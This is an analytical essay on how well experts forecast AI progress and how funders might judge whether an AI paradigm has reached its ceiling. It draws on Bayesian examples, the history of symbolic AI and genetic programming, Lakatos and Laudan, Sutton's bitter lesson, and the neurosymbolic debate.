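Forecasts of test results are the best check on expert judgement because they can be scored within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 specialists and superforecasters, the latter being people with strong records of predicting all kinds of events. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which covered climate, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. On AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would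 do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters were further off, so knowledge of the field seems to have helped a little.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in late 2025, when it asked for forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the article noted that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Forecasts also varied widely, with the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

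Forecasters have done better on other tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results and finds that most were fairly close. The table combines some of these forecasts with those from the institute's panel.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% in 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% in 2025 | 72.6% |
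| Cybench, computer security | 62% in 2025 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming | 14% in 2026 | 33% shortly after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Recent forecasters have been too cautious more often than too optimistic, at least about test scores. Simon was too optimistic, so no standard correction applies to expert forecasts. Experts who underestimate the speed of progress have not necessarily set the ceiling too low. For example, a model that reaches 33% on a test about five years earlier than forecast might still level off at 60%.

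Forecasts of a paradigm's ceiling are harder to score fairly, because a success can refute a claimed limit but failures cannot confirm it. An expert who is right about a ceiling may wait decades for credit, and gets little of the feedback that improves judgement in other fields. There is therefore no good evidence that experts can recognise a ceiling better than an outsider who reads the same results carefully.

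### Are language models a dead end?

Several prominent researchers think that language models lack something important, but they disagree about what it is.

Before he left Meta in 2025, LeCun said scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Transformer. He wants systems to learn how the world works from video and other observations. His proposed design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignores unpredictable details, such as the exact value of every pixel. One version has let a robot move objects it had not seen before.

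Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is a more surprising critic because supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay argues that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

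Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. Still, he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was only five to twenty years away.

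LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever all want machines that learn more from less experience. Transformer uses driving to illustrate the gap between human and machine learning. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. Even a much smaller gap would be worth explaining, but this comparison exaggerates it, because Waymo's system is not a language model and a sixteen-year-old has already spent years learning how objects and people move.

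The systems these three propose would still learn by adjusting the connections in a neural network. They predict a limit for one family of designs, like the limits in Minsky and Papert's theorems, and expect connectionism itself to go further. Marcus made a stronger claim in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, arguing that scaling laws are only observations that may stop holding, and that reliable AI will need to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation.

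Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, by contrast, argued in May 2025 that current algorithms could automate most office work without further improvement if developers collected enough of the right data for each job. This claim is narrower than one about AGI, but it is unusually clear about what it assumes. It will be proved wrong if companies collect that data and the systems still can't do the jobs.

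Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (January 2026) called LeCun's view of scaling "more or less consensus". The AAAI survey suggests it is a majority view, but about a quarter of respondents did not share it. The NLP researchers' wrong guesses about their colleagues' views are another reason to distrust casual reports of a consensus.

Many of these people also have money at stake. LeCun and Sutskever have founded companies to pursue alternatives, while Douglas and Bricken's employer sells access to language models. Academic surveys reduce this problem, but university researchers may know less about the newest systems, which companies often test for months before releasing.

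## How much a shortfall should change the estimate of a ceiling

Expert forecasts are little help in judging a paradigm's ceiling, so a funder has to decide how much weight to give its failures. A failure is evidence of a low ceiling only to the extent that it is more common among paradigms with low ceilings than among those with high ones. Failures usually fit a low ceiling, but nearly every young paradigm fails at most things, including the paradigms that later succeed.

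### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that researchers are using 200 young paradigms to try to build systems that translate as well as a professional. Half of the paradigms have a low ceiling, so no version of them will ever translate that well, and half have a high one. The researchers give each paradigm a simple translation test early on, then retest those that fail, using a thousand times more compute. The numbers are illustrative.

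| | Low ceiling | High ceiling | Share with a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paradigms | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Fail the early test | 95 | 85 | 53% |
| Fail again with a thousand times more compute | 90 | 30 | 75% |

Someone who starts with even odds should therefore raise their probability of a low ceiling only from 50% to 53% after an early failure. A failure that persists after the extra compute is much stronger evidence, because most of the high-ceiling paradigms have passed by then. Of the 60 that pass on the second attempt, 55 have a high ceiling.

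Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a low ceiling by the same amount whatever the starting estimate. The multiplier is the failure rate of low-ceiling paradigms divided by that of high-ceiling ones, which is 95/85, or about 1.1, for the early test and 90/30, or 3, for failing both tests. After both failures, someone who began at 20% would end at 43% and someone who began at 80% would end at 92%, so they could agree about every test result and still disagree about what to fund.

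The 30 is the least certain number in the table because it depends on the assumption that most high-ceiling paradigms were short of compute. If most of them instead lacked a method, extra compute would not help, and perhaps 70 rather than 30 would fail again. The probability of a low ceiling would then be 90/160, or 56%. In the early 1960s, for example, Widrow's group lacked a method for training a second layer, and a faster machine would not have provided one.

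A long list of failures may also be weaker evidence than it looks if the failures share a cause. Ten independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of a low ceiling, would together raise the probability of a low ceiling from 50% to about 72%. But if a network fails at ten tasks because nobody can train its hidden layer, the ten failures count for little more than one.

If funders withdraw after an early failure, the paradigm never gets the extra compute. It then makes no progress whether its ceiling is high or low, so that lack of progress should not change anyone's estimate of the ceiling.

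### The paradigms that did not come back

To estimate how often paradigms recover from early failure, we would need the history of all the ones that started badly. People mostly retell the history of the ones that recovered, and nobody has counted the rest. Suppose ten approaches succeeded after a very poor start. The recovery rate is 50% if twenty approaches started that badly, but only 2% if five hundred did.

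Japan's Fifth Generation project is a useful contrasting case. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year project in 1982 to build computers for symbolic AI, at a cost of roughly $400 million. The machines ran logic programs. Given a rule about grandfathers and the facts that Taro is Hanako's father and Hanako is Ken's mother, such a program infers that Taro is Ken's grandfather. The planners hoped that very fast inference would lead to computers that understood speech and translated between languages.

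The project achieved the speed it sought. By 1992 its largest machines linked hundreds of processors and made on the order of 100 million inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as a good logic-programming system could make when the project began. One of the project's programs settled open questions in algebra. But the machines came nowhere near understanding ordinary speech or translating well, and there was little demand for them because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap.

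This looks like the third row of the table, a failure that persisted after a thousandfold increase in inference speed. It is strong evidence that faster inference alone would not have been enough, but weaker evidence about symbolic AI as a whole, because people still had to write the facts and rules, and the project did little to remove that bottleneck.

Genetic programming, which John Koza of Stanford popularised around 1990, is harder to classify. A computer generates thousands of small random programs, scores each on a task, keeps the better ones and swaps random pieces between them. Suppose the task is to compute x² + x. One candidate computes x × x and another computes x + 3. If the computer happens to replace the 3 with the whole first program, it gets x + x × x, which is correct.

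By Koza's own account, increasing his compute by about five orders of magnitude over some fifteen years took him from toy problems to circuits that matched patented designs. Yet genetic programming never became a common way to write software. Most random swaps break a working program, and the number of possible swaps grows quickly with its length. People still use the method for narrower jobs, such as finding a formula that fits a set of measurements.

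In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which, like genetic programming, keeps and modifies the best-scoring programs, but uses language models to generate the changes. Someone counting revivals could reasonably classify genetic programming as a failure, a modest success or a partial revival.

Historians who wanted a fair sample would have to settle such questions in advance. They could take every approach that appeared in conference programmes and grant records in, say, 1975, including those with only a handful of papers. They would then record what each one failed at, how much money and compute it received afterwards, and what new methods were applied to it. Approaches that nobody tried again would need a separate category, because they are not known to have failed.

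Even then the answer would be rough. If 8 out of 40 approaches recovered, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. AI may not have had 40 approaches different enough to count separately.

### Patience with young research programmes

Philosophers of science have also asked how long it is reasonable to keep working on a theory that has failed a test. Imre Lakatos, in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), thought it could be decades. He argued that scientists work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of basic ideas and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they can change. When a prediction fails, they normally adjust the belt and keep the core. In connectionism, the core would be learning by changing the strengths of connections, and the belt would include the number of layers and the training rule.

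A failed prediction is hard to interpret because the instruments may be inadequate or the theory may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes an astronomical example of each. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, because it was too small for earlier instruments. In the second example, Mercury's orbit departed from what Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have hoped that an undiscovered body or better measurements would explain the difference, but Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

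Lakatos did not want scientists to excuse every failure. He called a programme progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts that turn out to be true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what they already know. The comparison with AI paradigms is loose because they produce working systems rather than predictions, but a fair equivalent test would be whether each improvement also helps with tasks its designers did not have in mind. XCON looks degenerating by that standard, since much of the work on it only kept it doing the same job.

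But Lakatos also allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme, because it might recover. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Lecture 14*, notes that critics attacked this allowance, since an attempt to set strict rules seemed to have ended up permitting almost anything. The allowance would have justified continued work on neural networks in 1965, but it would equally justify work on the Fifth Generation's logic machines today.

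Larry Laudan, another philosopher of the 1970s, made the problem easier by separating the decision to accept a theory, which means treating it as true, from the decision to pursue it, which means working on it. He held that scientists should accept the theories that have solved the most problems, but that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is currently solving problems fastest. Suppose one tradition has solved 80 problems and adds 2 a year, while a newer one has solved 20 and adds 15 a year. A researcher could sensibly accept the older tradition's theories while working in the newer one, which would overtake the older in less than five years if both rates held.

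This distinction is helpful because much of the argument about AI treats doubt about a paradigm as a reason to stop working on it. But the rate of progress is a poor guide to a young paradigm, which has little record to measure. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, the philosopher Barbara von Eckardt (1990) criticised Laudan's rule, focusing on whether cognitive science, then also fairly young, was worth pursuing. In 1965 neural networks had solved few problems and were solving few new ones, so researchers following the rule would have chosen symbolic AI. They would have favoured networks soon after AlexNet won its contest in 2012, when networks were no longer at risk of being abandoned.

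A funder can justify a small grant to a slow-moving paradigm on other grounds. Ten grants of $1 million, each with an independent 5% chance of producing something worth $100 million, would cost $10 million and produce $50 million in value on average. They would be a good bet even though there is a 60% chance that all ten would fail.

### The first-step fallacy

Early success can mislead, as early failure can. Dreyfus's 2012 article *A History of First Step Fallacies* credits Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake of treating a limited early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. Bar-Hillel had warned similarly about partial success in translation.

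The same arithmetic applies to early successes. If 90% of high-ceiling paradigms and 80% of low-ceiling ones can handle some toy problem, success on it lowers the probability of a low ceiling only from 50% to 47%. Simon's 1957 forecasts relied heavily on successes of this kind.

Sometimes, however, an early method does lead to the eventual goal. Programs that could barely play chess in the 1950s used tree search, and so did Deep Blue. An early success is better evidence of a high ceiling when the same method keeps working on harder versions of the problem than when someone has to solve each version separately.

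### The bitter lesson

If early successes and failures don't predict much about a paradigm's ceiling, the kind of method it uses might. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern he saw across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Later the program stops improving, and a more general method that uses far more computation produces the breakthrough.

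He attributes this to researchers planning as though they will always have the same amount of compute, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to do better. But compute becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and search and learning are the methods best able to use the extra compute. Besides chess and Go, he cites a 1970s speech-recognition competition in which statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

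This pattern would be very useful to a funder if it were reliable. A weak system based on learning might deserve patience, while a stronger one built on hand-written knowledge might be close to its limit. Cyc, a system of the second kind, fits the pattern well.

Chess fits the argument of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" less neatly than he suggests, because Deep Blue needed a lot of human chess knowledge as well as massive search. Chess is also an awkward example for anyone who uses the essay to argue for neural networks over symbolic AI, because tree search is a symbolic method.

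Sutton chose his examples knowing which methods had won, so they have the same selection problem as stories about revivals. The Fifth Generation project put huge amounts of computation into general-purpose inference, and Koza did the same with a general-purpose search for programs. Neither produced the breakthrough its supporters wanted. These failures don't contradict Sutton, who claims that breakthroughs come from methods that can use more computation, not that every such method produces one. But they mean the bitter lesson is much more useful for ruling methods out than for predicting which will succeed.

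The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had shifted to designing networks and their training, and to collecting and labeling data. Convolutional networks, for instance, are designed around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

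Later experiments partly support both Brooks and Sutton. Plain networks without convolution did worse than AlexNet on photographs despite using more compute, as Brooks would expect. But vision transformers, which also have little built-in knowledge of images, overtook a standard convolutional design once they had enough data, roughly as Sutton's argument implies.

Brooks also thought that researchers should count all the resources a solution uses. He wrote that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that chips were improving more slowly than before. He expected the growing cost of training to be unsustainable. Companies have so far kept paying for more compute, so his warning was early and may prove wrong. He had a stronger case that training was becoming too expensive for university departments. But his objection mostly concerns the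 practical limit, while Sutton is writing about what works when compute is no longer scarce.

### When an addition changes the paradigm

Brooks's point about hidden human work raises a harder question. If people keep adding to a paradigm until it succeeds, has it passed its supposed limit, or have they replaced it?

Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for something that survives small changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, this let him distinguish revising a set of ideas from rejecting it wholesale. Lakatos held that the hard core of a research programme never changes, so a programme with a new core is a new programme. Laudan allowed ideas to move in and out of the core over time. His view seems closer to how AI has developed, but it makes it harder to say when a paradigm has failed.

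If the core of connectionism is learning by adjusting connections, some common additions are easy to classify and others are not.

| Addition | What it changes | Still connectionism? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | There are more connections to adjust | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards guide the adjustments | Yes |
| Written intermediate steps | The network runs many times on its own output | Yes, for most purposes |
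| Code interpreter | A conventional program does some of the calculation | Disputed |
| Built-in proof checker | A symbolic program decides which answers to accept | A hybrid |

Gary Marcus thinks the last two kinds of addition prove him right. He has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that AI needs both neural networks and symbols, a combination now called neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that models such as OpenAI's o3 can write a Python program and have an interpreter run it. The interpreter follows exact rules that it did not learn. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, agrees that such a combination is neurosymbolic. Marcus also cited xAI's results for its Grok 4 model, which did much better on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard set of questions, when it could use tools. He read xAI's graph as showing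 that Grok 4's gains from extra compute alone were levelling off, although he admitted that the graph's units were unclear.

*The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (Marcus, 2026) made a bolder claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with a language model. Leaked source code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which Marcus compared to classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and that "the paradigm has changed".

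Sutton disagrees. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), republished from *Nature*, he says that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Hinton was harsher in 2018, when, by Marcus's account, he compared such hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car.

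Marcus is right that many leading systems are no longer just neural networks, and that some prominent connectionists dismissed hybrids too quickly. A code interpreter, for example, does exact work that a language model does unreliably. But the label "neurosymbolic" covers so much that claims about it are hard to test. Belle and Marcus themselves call the approach a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). If ordinary branching code around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, then Rosenblatt's simulated perceptron of 1958 was neurosymbolic too, because it ran as a conventional program on an IBM computer.

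A Python interpreter also differs from the symbolic AI of the 1970s because it contains no knowledge of the user's problem. MYCIN's programmers wrote knowledge about bacteria into the system, whereas a network with an interpreter has to work out for itself what program to write. Giving GPT-2 the same interpreter would have achieved very little. One can therefore see the interpreter as a tool like a calculator, and most people would not say that a calculator changes what kind of mind its owner has.

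Researchers can find out how much the model and the software around it (the harness) each contribute by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough comparison. Scores rose sharply when newer models used the same harness, and again when GPT-6 Astra switched to the harness with OpenAI's own features, so both mattered a great deal on that test. We would need a similar comparison for Claude Code before saying that its gains came from symbolic code and not from better models.

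The computer scientist Jiayuan Mao told *Nature* that a pure network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy at answering questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another. Her hybrid, which used a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many examples, and 92% with a hundredth as many. This is a large practical advantage, but since both systems reached 99%, the symbolic part reduced the data needed on this task without raising the ceiling.

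The success of a hybrid is therefore good evidence for using hybrids, but much weaker evidence that networks alone could never have done the job. To test that second claim, its supporters would have to name the task and say beforehand whether a network may write out its reasoning, keep notes or run code. Many engineers have no reason to wait for the result. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Nature* that she considers the argument a distraction and will use anything that makes her robots better.
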